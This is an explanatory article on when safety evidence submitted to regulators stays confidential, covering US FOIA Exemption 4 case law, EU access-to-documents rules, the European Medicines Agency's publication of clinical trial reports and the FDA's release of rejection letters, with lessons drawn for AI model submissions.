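# Confidentiality of safety evidence submitted to AI regulators

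## What developers submit and when the law keeps it secret

Safety evidence is the material a company gives an authority or reviewer to show how dangerous or safe its product is. Makers of drugs, pesticides and aircraft have submitted it for decades. Developers of advanced AI models now do so too, sometimes because a statute requires it and sometimes by agreement with government testers or with outside reviewers, independent organisations that see unpublished evidence and report on it. Once a public authority holds the evidence, almost anyone has the right to request it under a freedom-of-information law. What the requester receives depends on the law's listed exemptions, most of which legislators wrote long before there were AI models to test.

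### What a submission contains

A full submission for an AI model contains several kinds of document. Capability tests measure what the model can do that might cause harm, such as how much it helps a beginner grow a pathogen or break into a company's network. Safeguard tests measure how well the developer's protections hold when testers try to get round them. In the risk assessment, the developer argues from those results that releasing the model is acceptable, and should state what remains uncertain. Incident reports record what went wrong, after release or inside the company. A description of security measures explains how the developer guards the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who copies them has the model.

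Developers give two reasons for withholding such material. The first is to protect commercial information from competitors. This includes trade secrets, which have commercial value because they are not generally known and which their owners take reasonable steps to keep secret. It also includes the wider class of confidential business information, which regulators may or must withhold even when it does not qualify as a trade secret. The second reason is to keep security-sensitive information from attackers. Information is security-sensitive if it could help someone cause harm, regardless of its commercial value.

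A cheaper way of training a model is commercially valuable and, on its own, fairly harmless. A prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards has little market value, and sharing it with rival developers would do some good, but nobody wants it made public. The bare fact that a model failed a test may be neither commercially valuable nor dangerous to publish. It embarrasses the developer, though it arguably also helps attackers choose which model to try.

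The main argument for publishing safety evidence is that outsiders can then check both the developer and the regulator. A regulator has limited staff, works largely from evidence that the company chose to produce, and has its own reasons not to reopen a decision. Independent scientists can spot a badly designed test, or ask why a regulator accepted evidence from one company that it would not accept from another.

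But publication lets rivals read for free what the developer paid to learn, and it shows attackers which protections failed. It may also reduce candour, the willingness to look for, record and fully report unfavourable findings, if staff write more guardedly for strangers. The claim about candour is a prediction about behaviour, so it needs a kind of evidence that the other two mostly don't.

### Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act

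The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. The important one for company submissions is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person outside government and that is "privileged or confidential".

The trade-secret half covers only information that relates directly to the process of making a product. The Department of Justice's guide to the Act traces this working definition to a 1983 ruling of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of these cases. In 2001 the same court refused trade-secret status to information about which features an airbag had and how it performed, because this described only the end product. A training recipe would probably qualify as a trade secret, but a model's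 score on a hazard test looks much more like the airbag information.

Most disputes concern commercial information rather than trade secrets, and for forty-five years they were about the meaning of "confidential", which Congress left undefined. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit read a harm requirement into the word. An agency could withhold commercial information only if its release would probably impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in future, or cause substantial harm to the submitter's competitive position.

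The case closest to voluntary AI testing then came from the nuclear industry. In 1984 a requester asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reports on plant construction and operation that a consortium of plant operators had submitted voluntarily. The consortium had compiled them from candid comments by plant employees, according to ELR's case summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) reports that an appeals panel twice sent the case back for better evidence because the government had not properly shown how disclosure would impair the information it received. The full court then voted seven to four to keep the *National Parks* test for information that a company must submit, but to treat volunteered information as automatically confidential if the company does not customarily release it to the public. The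 judges reasoned that the government needs companies to keep volunteering information, whereas its concern with compelled information is whether it is reliable.

The new rule made evidence on impairment unnecessary, and none ever arrived. Confidentiality also kept some warnings from the public. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *NRC's Relationship With INPO* that about 12 times in two years the commission had issued no notice of its own about a potential problem, because the consortium had already warned the industry in reports that the public could not read.

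The Supreme Court dropped the harm requirement entirely in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in food stamps every year. After a trial, the district judge found that release could do the stores some competitive harm, but not *substantial* harm, and ordered disclosure. The Supreme Court majority relied instead on 1960s dictionaries, which defined "confidential" as private or secret and didn't mention competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. The dissenters would have required proof of some harm. The ruling is a large change for developers legally required to file safety evidence, because they can now rely mostly on their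 habit of keeping the material private, rather than on proof that disclosure would harm them. The legal scholar Varadarajan (2024) argues in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* that the ruling has made it easier for firms to hide damaging information from journalists and watchdog groups.

The majority did not decide whether the assurance of privacy is strictly necessary, which gives agencies some influence over what stays confidential. Under the Department of Justice's October 2019 guidance, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, an assurance may be express, or implied by an agency's long practice of protecting similar records. But a company that submits information after the agency has announced that it will publish it cannot claim confidentiality, and a federal court in California ruled that way in 2020 against submitters to the Labor Department. An AI testing body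 could settle much of this in advance by telling developers which parts of a submission it means to publish.

Without such a notice, the exemption covers a great deal of safety evidence. The D.C. Circuit's *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023) arose from the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that, after an employee found a piece of flight-control software activating at ordinary speeds, it let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continue to believe that the software worked only in one rare manoeuvre. While the agency was deciding whether the repaired plane could fly again, a passengers' group asked for the documents behind the decision. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them.

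The group lost on every point. Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen", but the judges wanted an explicit statement that the documents would become public. The FAA's own comments were exempt where they would reveal what Boeing had supplied. Boeing's methods of showing compliance were not secret law, because they bound nobody else. The agency could not usefully release the parts that weren't confidential either, since according to a Boeing paralegal even the tables of contents revealed the company's approach to certification. This was about as strong a case as outsiders could have for checking a regulator's work, but that made no difference because Exemption 4 contains no public interest test.

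The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information has limits. The D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that the information must be commercial in itself, and that bad commercial consequences from disclosure are not enough. By that reasoning, a developer's fear of losing customers over a poor test result does not show that the result is commercial information. The information must also come from outside government. In 1969 a New York court ruled that the Veterans Administration had not "obtained" its test data on hearing aids from the manufacturers, because government staff had run the tests on government equipment. In 2004, however, an appeals court treated government inspectors' notes on the weight, colour and moisture of raisins as information obtained from the raisin company. A government laboratory's own tests of a developer's model fall somewhere between these two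 cases.

The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 imposes a separate harm test. An agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if a law prohibits disclosure. Courts disagree about what this adds to Exemption 4. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in 2022 that the protected interests are the submitter's commercial or financial ones, so an agency must foresee harm to the business. A California district court had held in 2019 that loss of privacy is itself the harm, which means the 2016 test adds almost nothing to the exemption. The stricter reading has had some effect. In a May 2026 ruling summarised in Blutstein (2026), *Court opinions issued May 8, 2026*, the Sixth Circuit rejected the withholding of purely logistical documents and one insurance negotiator's name because the Tennessee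 Valley Authority, a federal power company, had pointed to no foreseeable commercial harm.

### When the document is dangerous

Whether Exemption 4 covers a document does not depend on whether the document would help an attacker. The exemptions that come closer to addressing that risk fit AI submissions badly.

Exemption 1 protects national defence and foreign policy secrets that officials have properly classified. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, a category that fits a private company's test notes poorly. Exemption 3 applies where another statute specifically requires or permits withholding. The Agriculture Department relied on it early in the food-stamp case and lost, because the statute it cited did not cover the sales figures. Congress could write a statute for AI test methods, but the statute would have to cite Exemption 3 expressly,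 as every such law since 2009 must.

Exemption 7(F) comes closest in substance because it covers records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. But it applies only to records that an agency compiled for law-enforcement purposes, and a standards body that tests models by agreement will struggle to show that. Officials will therefore be strongly tempted to protect dangerous passages as business secrets, but the commercial exemption lapses if the developer publishes a passage or no longer cares whether it stays private, however dangerous the contents.

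### Notice to the submitter and suits to block release

An exemption under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets an agency withhold a record but does not by itself require it to. The Supreme Court settled this in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), after the carmaker sued to stop the government from releasing reports on its employment of women and minorities. The Court held that FOIA gives a company no right to block disclosure of records it has submitted. The company can still use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on court review of agency action, to challenge the agency's decision to release them, in what is known as a reverse-FOIA suit.

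The submitter's strongest legal basis in such a suit is the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that forbids federal employees to disclose business information unless the law authorises it. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the act covers at least everything Exemption 4 covers, so in that court an agency generally must withhold whatever the exemption allows it to withhold. The Department of Justice notes that *Argus Leader* widened Exemption 4, so the act may no longer cover everything the exemption does.

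A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify a business before releasing information it may want to protect, and to hear its objections, which gives the business time to sue before the release. In the food-stamp case, the Agriculture Department lost at trial and chose not to appeal, but it alerted the retailers, and their trade association took the case to the Supreme Court and won. In the 737 MAX case, the FAA's specialists reviewed Boeing's objections and agreed with the vast majority of them.

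### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public access to documents of the EU institutions. On paper, its *Article 4 Exceptions* (2001) separate security and commercial reasons for secrecy more cleanly than American law does. An institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, regardless of the public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

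EU institutions must normally make a concrete and individual assessment of each requested document. EU judges have created an exception, the general presumption of confidentiality, which lets an institution refuse access to a whole category of documents without examining each one. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* gives as examples the Commission's files on State aid, mergers and infringement proceedings against member states. In all three areas, sectoral rules already restrict who may see the file. The courts declined to extend the presumption to clinical reports on medicines.

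The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, was dealing with a report similar to an AI safety submission. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms must assess the risks they create, report to the Commission, and later publish the report, with redactions where needed. In September 2023 a journalist asked the Commission for the first such report from X, formerly Twitter. The Commission refused and opened an investigation into X. It then argued that the report belonged to an investigation file and that a general presumption against disclosure covered it. It also said disclosure would make platforms reluctant to cooperate. X published a redacted version in November 2024.

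In *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, confirmed a finding of maladministration. She reasoned that a company cannot expect secrecy throughout a report that the law requires it to publish. On cooperation, she said that platforms must by law provide the information and face fines if they don't. She also rejected the Commission's view that the wish to scrutinise a platform's compliance is a private interest, which would leave nothing to weigh against secrecy. The Commission did not accept her recommendation, and an Ombudsman cannot compel it to.

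The presumption may well spread further. According to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, the Commission wrote it into its internal rules in 2024 and extended it to Digital Services Act cases without citing any court ruling. Mendes (2020) accepts that presumptions can serve citizens in restricted circumstances, but finds that their shifting criteria have closed off whole categories of documents. Requesters also cannot count on an overriding public interest to secure disclosure, since it plays only a weak role in EU law, according to Wyatt's *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*.

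The United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act 2000 protects trade secrets and commercial interests (section 43) and national security (section 24) only where the public interest in secrecy outweighs that in disclosure. Information supplied in confidence (section 41) and information from or about the security services (section 23) are exempt without that balancing, although judges consider the public interest when deciding whether a duty of confidence exists.

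### The same report in Washington and Brussels

Suppose a developer gives the same test report to a U.S. federal testing body and to the European Commission. The report contains a score for how well the model attacks computer networks, the prompts that got past its safeguards, and two pages on an unpublished training technique. A journalist then requests the report from both institutions.

The official in Washington must decide whether each passage is commercial information from the developer, whether the developer actually keeps it private, and whether releasing it would foreseeably harm the developer's business. The training pages easily meet this test. The score may not, and if the developer has already put it in a press release, the exemption no longer covers it. The prompts are the most dangerous part of the report, but unless Exemption 1, 3 or 7(F) applies, the official has to justify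 withholding them on commercial grounds. Before releasing anything the developer might claim is confidential, the official notifies the developer, which may sue.

The official in Brussels applies a different test, asking whether disclosing each passage would undermine public security or the developer's commercial interests. If only commercial interests are at stake, the official also asks whether an overriding public interest outweighs the harm. Public security covers the prompts, so the official can withhold them without weighing the public interest. The training pages are commercial and probably stay secret. For the score, the official weighs the public interest in disclosure against the commercial harm, taking into account the duty of confidentiality that Article 78 of the EU AI Act places on the authorities. Where the answer is unclear, the official consults the developer, who can ask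 the EU's General Court to annul a decision to release. But if the Commission has opened an investigation into the developer and takes the same position it took over X, the official can refuse the whole report without reading it.

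## European Medicines Agency: publishing clinical trial reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for sale across the European Union, once refused to release entire files of trial reports, much as the Commission refused to release X's risk report. In 2025 it published more than two million pages of them. The change required an Ombudsman's inquiry and several lawsuits, and was interrupted for a long time. Almost all of the dispute concerns commercial secrecy, because a report on how patients responded to a slimming pill would not help anyone planning harm.

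### The refused request of 2007

A clinical study report is a company's full account of one trial, covering the design, methods, results and statistical analysis, and can run to thousands of pages. In June 2007 researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre, a Danish institute that reviews medical evidence, asked EMA for the reports and protocols of trials on two anti-obesity drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. They said that published accounts of drug trials were often biased and that they wanted to redo the analysis themselves. EMA refused, citing the companies' commercial interests, and the researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, then Nikiforos Diamandouros.

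EMA gave more reasons for withholding the reports as the inquiry went on, according to the European Ombudsman's decision on the complaint. It cited TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, which requires governments to protect companies' test data. It then cited the privacy of trial participants, and after that the workload, since the file on one of the drugs came to about 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages each. It argued that rivals could use the reports to start developing a similar medicine and to work out a company's long-term plans. On the public interest, it said the researchers hadn't proved that disclosure would save lives. They replied that they couldn't prove it without the evidence they were asking for. Anyone who wants to see an AI developer's unpublished test results would have the same problem.

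Diamandouros sent staff to inspect the file in October 2009. The reports followed a standard international layout. They contained nothing on the drugs' composition or manufacture, and they identified patients only by number. An EMA representative gave the staff the tables of contents but said that even these were confidential.

EMA had by then named three kinds of commercially confidential information: research that a company has not yet patented, trade secrets about formulae and manufacturing, and commercial confidences such as marketing plans. Diamandouros found that the reports fitted none of them. Both drugs already had patents. Trials in patients come at the end of development, so a report on them contains little that would help a rival make the drug. Competitors could also learn roughly as much about a company's strategy from the assessments EMA already published. He found maladministration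 in May 2010. In August EMA agreed to release the reports and to treat later requests the same way.

One of the two drugs, rimonabant, left the market during the dispute. EMA recommended suspending it, sales stopped in November 2008, and the Commission withdrew its licence two months later. EMA cited this as proof that its supervision worked. It may have been, but for more than a year of the dispute patients were taking a drug whose trial reports no outsider could check. The same researchers had asked the Danish Medicines Agency for reports on a different anti-obesity drug, and the agency took a year to agree to release them. The manufacturer complained, but the Danish health ministry upheld the decision, and the researchers received 56 reports.

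### Release on request and the lawsuits of 2013

EMA set out its new approach in Policy 0043, an access policy that took effect in December 2010. Under it, anyone can request documents from a company's application for approval. EMA consults the company, removes whatever it accepts as confidential or personal, and releases the rest. By April 2013 it had released more than 1.9 million pages, according to EMA's *European Medicines Agency receives interim decisions of the General Court* (2013), and no company had challenged the policy in court until that year.

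Two American companies then sued EMA, AbbVie over three study reports on Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug that was among the world's best-selling medicines, and InterMune over Esbriet, its treatment for a lung disease. InterMune had the more sympathetic case because a competitor had requested its documents, as Arnold & Porter's *Interim relief granted in challenge to EMA's decision* (2013) notes, and Esbriet was the only product it sold, according to BioCentury's *AbbVie drops suits against EMA*. AbbVie took the broader position, arguing that EMA could release nothing from a company's application. It told the press that it objected to detailed patient data reaching its rivals, Pharmafile reported, but the disputed documents were study reports, not the underlying records of each patient.

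On 25 April 2013 the President of the General Court, the EU's lower court, barred EMA from releasing either set of documents until the court had ruled. He thought the question of principle was too important to settle in a preliminary hearing. In November the Vice-President of the Court of Justice, the higher court, overturned the AbbVie order. He held that a company seeking to block release must prove that disclosing the specific information it wants to protect is likely to cause serious and irreparable damage. InterMune's order was also overturned on appeal. The company chose not to argue for a new one (Murray, 2014, *A surprising development in the case of InterMune vs the EMA*).

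AbbVie then proposed specific redactions for the first time. EMA accepted some, rejected others and released the redacted reports in April 2014. AbbVie dropped its suits, and InterMune later dropped its own. The companies had delayed the documents' release by more than a year, and the courts still hadn't decided whether trial reports are confidential.

The settlement led to an unusually close examination of what a company wanted to hide. Emily O'Reilly, who had succeeded Diamandouros as Ombudsman, obtained the unredacted reports, compared them with the released versions and sent EMA 75 questions. In its reply, *Your Own-Initiative Inquiry OI/3/2014/(BEH)FOR* (2015), EMA conceded that it should not have made many of the redactions, and blamed the volume of documents and time pressure. AbbVie had not objected when EMA later released those same passages to another requester.

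Most of the other redactions rested on AbbVie's claim that the information related to an "ongoing development programme". The European Ombudsman's *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR* (2016) notes that the documents dated from 2007 at the latest, and says EMA should demand evidence of such a programme instead of taking the company's word. Some of the redacted information looked important. The published text of one report described no clinically important differences between groups of patients, but O'Reilly thought the redacted figures suggested otherwise for at least some groups. EMA also withheld the batch numbers of the trial drugs, although manufacturers print such numbers on every box they sell.

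EMA had 13 full-time staff working on requests, who released 167,309 pages in 2014, and it argued that justifying every redacted word would slow them down dramatically. O'Reilly accepted a general explanation at the first stage, provided that EMA gave a fuller one if a requester challenged it. She also suggested that companies file a schedule stating which future event, such as publication in a journal, would end the need for each redaction. Such a schedule would suit AI reports quite well, since secret training methods often become common knowledge by the following year.

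### The Tamiflu review

In the same month that EMA released the Humira reports, Tom Jefferson and colleagues published the Cochrane review of Tamiflu (oseltamivir), an influenza drug that governments had stockpiled for a pandemic. Earlier reviews had relied on journal articles, but many of the trials had never appeared in a journal. The Cochrane team instead obtained 107 clinical study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, from EMA and the manufacturers, Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, and based its review on them.

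In adults, Tamiflu shortened the time to first relief of symptoms by 16.8 hours (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 25.1), from 7 days to 6.3. The review found no significant effect on hospital admissions, and reducing them was one of the main reasons for stockpiling the drug. For every 100 adults treated, three to four more felt nauseous and four to five more vomited than on placebo.

The review shows what outsiders can do with full reports, but EMA deserves only part of the credit, since Roche supplied much of the material after years of public argument. The review did not end the dispute. When Joanna Dobson and colleagues analysed Roche's patient-level data for The Lancet in 2015, they found fewer hospital admissions among treated patients with confirmed influenza. The two teams disagreed about which patients to count, which is much easier to check with data on each patient.

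### What Policy 0070 publishes

People can only request documents if they know what to ask for. In October 2014, EMA adopted a second policy, numbered 0070, under which it publishes the clinical part of an application without waiting for a request. It covers applications submitted from 2015 onwards, and EMA published the first documents in October 2016. Policy 0043 still covers requests for all other documents.

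EMA publishes the study reports and the company's overview and summaries of the clinical evidence, along with three appendices to each report: the trial protocol, a blank copy of the form used to record each patient's data, and the statistical methods. It waits until the decision on the medicine is final, so that nobody can use the documents to put pressure on the regulators. It then publishes them whatever the outcome, even if it rejected the medicine or the company withdrew it. EMA currently aims to publish 120 days after its scientific committee gives its opinion.

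The company sends EMA a marked-up version with a written justification for each commercial passage it wants to redact. EMA accepts or rejects each redaction, and the company submits a final version. If the company goes to court over a rejected redaction, EMA publishes the documents with the disputed passages blacked out until the judge rules on the company's request for interim protection, according to its *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025). A lawsuit like AbbVie's, which delayed three whole reports in 2013, would now delay only a few passages.

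Information counts as commercially confidential under the policy only if it is not already public and its disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. According to EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data for medicinal products* (2019), clinical data in general do not qualify. An annex lists what might:

- plans for future studies, and exploratory measurements that hint at new uses for the drug
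- advice from regulators outside the EU
- details of the company's laboratory tests
- the reasoning behind a trial's sample size, though not the sample size itself

Even for items on the list, the company must justify the redaction. In May 2025 EMA issued guidance on another, non-commercial kind of redaction. A company may temporarily redact interim results from a trial that is still blinded, meaning that participants don't know who is getting the drug, because publishing them could compromise the trial. An AI regulator would have a similar reason to withhold test questions, which are much less useful once a developer can train a model on them.

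In return for openness, the companies got restrictions on how the reports can be used. Anyone who registers can view the reports on screen, but only people who prove their identity may download them, and only for non-commercial research. No reader may use them to seek approval for a medicine anywhere in the world. EMA takes no responsibility for enforcing these terms, but a company can enforce them in court. Campaigners had disliked the plans for such limits. When InterMune dropped its suit, a critic quoted by Pharmafile accused EMA of "suddenly rolling back its transparency plans".

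The policy's promised second phase, which would cover patient-level data (the separate records of each participant), has not begun. EMA worries that new techniques for linking databases could reveal who the patients are, and it wants to consult companies, researchers and patients first. A more basic obstacle is that EMA has traditionally judged medicines on the companies' own analyses without collecting the raw data, so the public can't request those data from it. The policy rules out asking for data solely in order to publish them, and EMA has only been piloting the analysis of raw data in its own evaluations, according to Citeline's *Data Packages, Inspections & Delayed Submissions*.

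### The PTC and MSD judgments

The courts ruled on the principle in cases about release on request. In November 2015 EMA decided to release a partly redacted clinical study report on Translarna, a medicine made by PTC Therapeutics, and partly redacted toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine made by MSD Animal Health. Both companies sued, arguing that a general presumption of confidentiality covered the reports in full. The General Court (2018) rejected PTC's argument and dismissed MSD's suit on the same day. It also dismissed a third suit that day, which the German company Pari Pharma had brought over EMA's own assessment reports on an inhaled antibiotic.

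PTC and MSD appealed. In September 2019 Advocate General Hogan, who advised the Court of Justice, sided with the companies on the harm to their commercial interests. *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* (Bore, 2020) reports that his opinion surprised many observers. The court disagreed with him in January 2020 and upheld the release of both companies' documents.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains that an institution may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality but does not have to, and can always examine the documents one by one. EMA had done that, so the companies could not insist that it apply the presumption.

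The court then asked whether release would harm the companies' commercial interests. A company that objects must explain how access would "specifically and actually" undermine those interests. It has to identify the passages, describe what the data are and what they are for, and show why harm is reasonably foreseeable, rather than just claim that competitors might misuse the data. It must provide this explanation before EMA decides, because judges assess the decision on the information that EMA had at the time. PTC had not done this, and its witness statements came too late. MSD had not identified the passages whose release would harm it, even at the General Court.

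Finally, the companies argued that release during the data exclusivity period, when makers of generic copies may not rely on the original company's data, would disrupt EMA's decisions on generic applications. The court answered that those decisions would be separate from the one on the original medicine, which EMA had already made.

This is a much heavier burden than American law places on a company after *Argus Leader*, when it mainly has to show that it kept the information private. But the judgment helps requesters only when the institution wants to be open. Other EU bodies can still use a general presumption, as the Commission did with X's report, and the judges did not say clearly which documents it covers. *We Can Only Presume* (2021), a case note on the ruling, describes this part of the law in its subtitle as "shrouded in mist".

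### Suspension and the COVID-19 redactions

By the time of the judgment, EMA had stopped most of its proactive publication. It suspended Policy 0070 in December 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote, and the pandemic prolonged the suspension. People still had a legal right to request documents, but publication without a request depended on EMA's own policy, which the agency could suspend when it was short of staff.

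EMA made an exception for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and the documents it published on them provide the best figures on how much companies need to hide. Quigley (2023), an EMA specialist, reports in the presentation *Policy 0070 relaunch* that the agency published 206,771 pages from 46 regulatory procedures. Companies proposed commercial redactions in 7 of the 46, and EMA accepted some in 3. Commercial redactions appeared on 21 pages, or about 0.01%. EMA rejected the other proposed redactions because the information was already public or the justification was too weak. The redactions it accepted covered information such as manufacturing details, laboratory tests and products that the company had stopped developing.

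The products were among the most valuable in the industry and competed with each other, so companies would surely have asked to redact more than they did if trial reports contained many commercial secrets. Judging by the figures, publication also seems workable when the regulator reviews each proposed redaction.

These page counts don't show that a medicine application contains almost no secrets. Policy 0070 covers only the clinical documents, while the recipe and the manufacturing process are elsewhere in the file. Companies and EMA also agree beforehand which documents are in scope, and any they leave out aren't counted. The 21 pages exclude redactions made to protect patients' privacy. A page count also doesn't measure importance, as the hidden Humira tables showed, and because EMA doesn't publish its verdicts on proposed redactions, outsiders can't judge whether the 21 pages deserved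 protection. These were also pandemic products, which governments were buying in bulk and the public was watching closely, so companies had more reason than usual to look open.

AI companies can't be expected to match this rate. Drug companies write their applications in an international format that keeps test results apart from manufacturing details, so much of the confidential information is already separated from the rest. An AI developer's risk assessment may explain in a single paragraph how the company trained a model and why it therefore considers the model safe.

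In one case, public pressure has since led EMA to publish more than Policy 0070 covers. The 209 documents it released in 2025 on the Comirnaty and Spikevax vaccines include some about quality and laboratory studies, including measurements of residual DNA. Vaccine files had also become public without the agency's consent after hackers stole some in 2020.

### The relaunch and the queue

EMA resumed publication in stages. From September 2023 it published reports on medicines with new active substances. In May 2025 it expanded this to all new applications, including those for new uses of existing medicines, except applications for generics and biosimilars, which are copies of existing medicines. It had published reports on some generics and biosimilars in the first year of the policy.

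EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) gives figures for all of 2025, including the four months before the extension. The agency published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures, totalling 2,439,274 pages, nearly twelve times as many as it released on request. The annexes do not give the share of pages with commercial redactions, so nobody can yet tell from the annual figures whether that share has stayed at 0.01% for ordinary medicines.

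Drug companies made 336 of the 732 requests for documents that EMA received in 2025, academics and research institutes made 137, and the media made 11. The companies were right that their rivals would want to read the documents, and AI developers should expect the same of their own rivals. The rivals don't necessarily gain much, because EMA removes whatever it accepts as confidential, but a regulator's staff will spend much of their time handling requests from industry.

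EMA rarely refuses requests outright. In 2025 it refused 14, 10 of them on commercial grounds, and granted 309 in full or in part. Delay is the greater obstacle. Medicines that EMA approved while publication was suspended were not added to the schedule when it resumed. *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024) set out a proposal to publish their trial reports only on request, because clearing the backlog would take too many staff. At the end of 2025, 421 requests were queued, and EMA had not started work on any of them.

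## US Food and Drug Administration: publishing rejection letters

The European Medicines Agency publishes a medicine's trial reports even when it refuses to approve the medicine. For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would not normally even confirm that a company had applied for approval. In 2025 it began posting its rejection letters online without consulting the companies concerned. It paused in April 2026, resumed in July and had apparently paused again by November. The FDA and its main critic agree that competitors can learn a lot from the letters, and each cites this to support its own position.

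### The letter and the confidentiality rule

When FDA finishes reviewing an application and cannot approve it as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter lists the deficiencies and often recommends a remedy, such as another trial. *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008), an FDA rule, introduced this letter to replace the separate "approvable" and "not approvable" letters. A company that fixes the problems can apply again, so a rejection is often temporary.

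The FDA writes its rejection letters itself, unlike trial reports, which companies write. The nearest AI equivalent would be a testing body's written explanation of why a developer's safety evidence falls short.

A 1985 regulation (21 CFR 314.430) bars FDA from disclosing that an application exists until it approves the drug, unless the application is already public knowledge. Even if it is, FDA may not release data from the file before approval, except that the commissioner may summarise selected safety and effectiveness data for public discussion of a specific issue, usually at a meeting of outside advisers. A parallel regulation covers biological products, and a third (21 CFR 20.61) protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information in FDA's files generally. Once FDA approves a drug, it releases the earlier rejection letters in redacted form. Letters about drugs it never approved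 stayed secret unless the company published them.

Brennan (2017) reported in *FDA Transparency* that FDA officials could not correct a company that described its rejection inaccurately. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, told a conference in June 2026 that it drove staff "crazy" when press releases did not quite match the rejection letters, according to BioSpace (2026).

### The proposal of 2010

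A transparency initiative that FDA began in 2009 led to a task force report in May 2010 with 21 proposals. The thirteenth was to publish each rejection letter when the agency sent it. FDA would have done the same with refuse-to-file letters, which tell a company that its application is too incomplete to review. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, the drugmaker GSK supported publication provided that FDA still protected details whose release would cause substantial competitive harm, while Bausch+Lomb warned that publication could reveal confidential trial designs.

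The FDA did not adopt the proposal. In 2011 it released parts of one letter before an advisory meeting, with the company's permission, and in 2013 the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, said the agency was discussing publication with industry. A later commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, supported publication at his confirmation hearing but decided against it in office. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, he later said the obstacle had been the staff needed to redact the letters, not industry's objections. Jungman described the same problem. Officials had considered letting companies review the redactions and appeal, but concluded that they lacked the staff. Jungman also described legal doubts, since an employee who released a secret by mistake might face criminal prosecution.

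### The 2015 comparison of letters and press releases

The best evidence for publishing the letters came from inside FDA. Peter Lurie, an associate commissioner, and his colleagues could read the confidential letters and compared them with what the companies had told the public. They published the results in the BMJ as *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015).

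The sample was all 61 applications that first received a complete response letter from FDA's drug centre between 11 August 2008 and 27 June 2013. The researchers split each letter and any press release about it into separate statements, sorted these into seven subject areas such as safety, efficacy and manufacturing, and counted a match when a press release covered the same issue as the letter. Companies issued no press release for 11 letters (18%), and for 13 more the press release matched nothing in the letter. The press releases covered 93 (14%) of the 687 reasons FDA had given.

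Companies disclosed about 15% of the FDA's safety and efficacy concerns. The agency's often repeated statement that companies left out 85% of its concerns comes from this figure. Companies were most open about requests for new trials, which they mentioned in 19 of 32 cases. Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) points out that this news is relatively flattering, since it suggests a clear way forward. In seven letters, the FDA raised higher death rates among patients taking the drug, but only one press release mentioned them.

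Karst and Torrente (2015), two lawyers at a firm that advises drug companies, criticized the study in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*. They objected that the researchers had not established which of the 687 reasons were important enough to investors that a listed company would have to disclose them, or how many of the companies had reporting duties at all. They also called the study advocacy by an agency that wanted the letters released. The first objection is fair and weakens the overall percentages, because nobody expects a short press release to list every manufacturing query. It does much less to explain why companies left out deaths. The study measured omission, so FDA overstated the findings when it later announced that companies "often misrepresent" its decisions.

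### From approved drugs to unapproved ones

On 10 July 2025 FDA published more than 200 rejection letters about drugs that it had since approved. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, called this "radical transparency" and said that companies had been playing a guessing game with the agency. Wicks and Butler (2025) noted in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that most of the letters were already on FDA's website in the files of the approved drugs. The main gain was therefore a single searchable collection.

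The main change came in September, when FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. Staff redacted trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but left in company names. Hogan Lovells' *(Update) FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics* estimates that in roughly two dozen cases the public first learned from FDA that an application existed.

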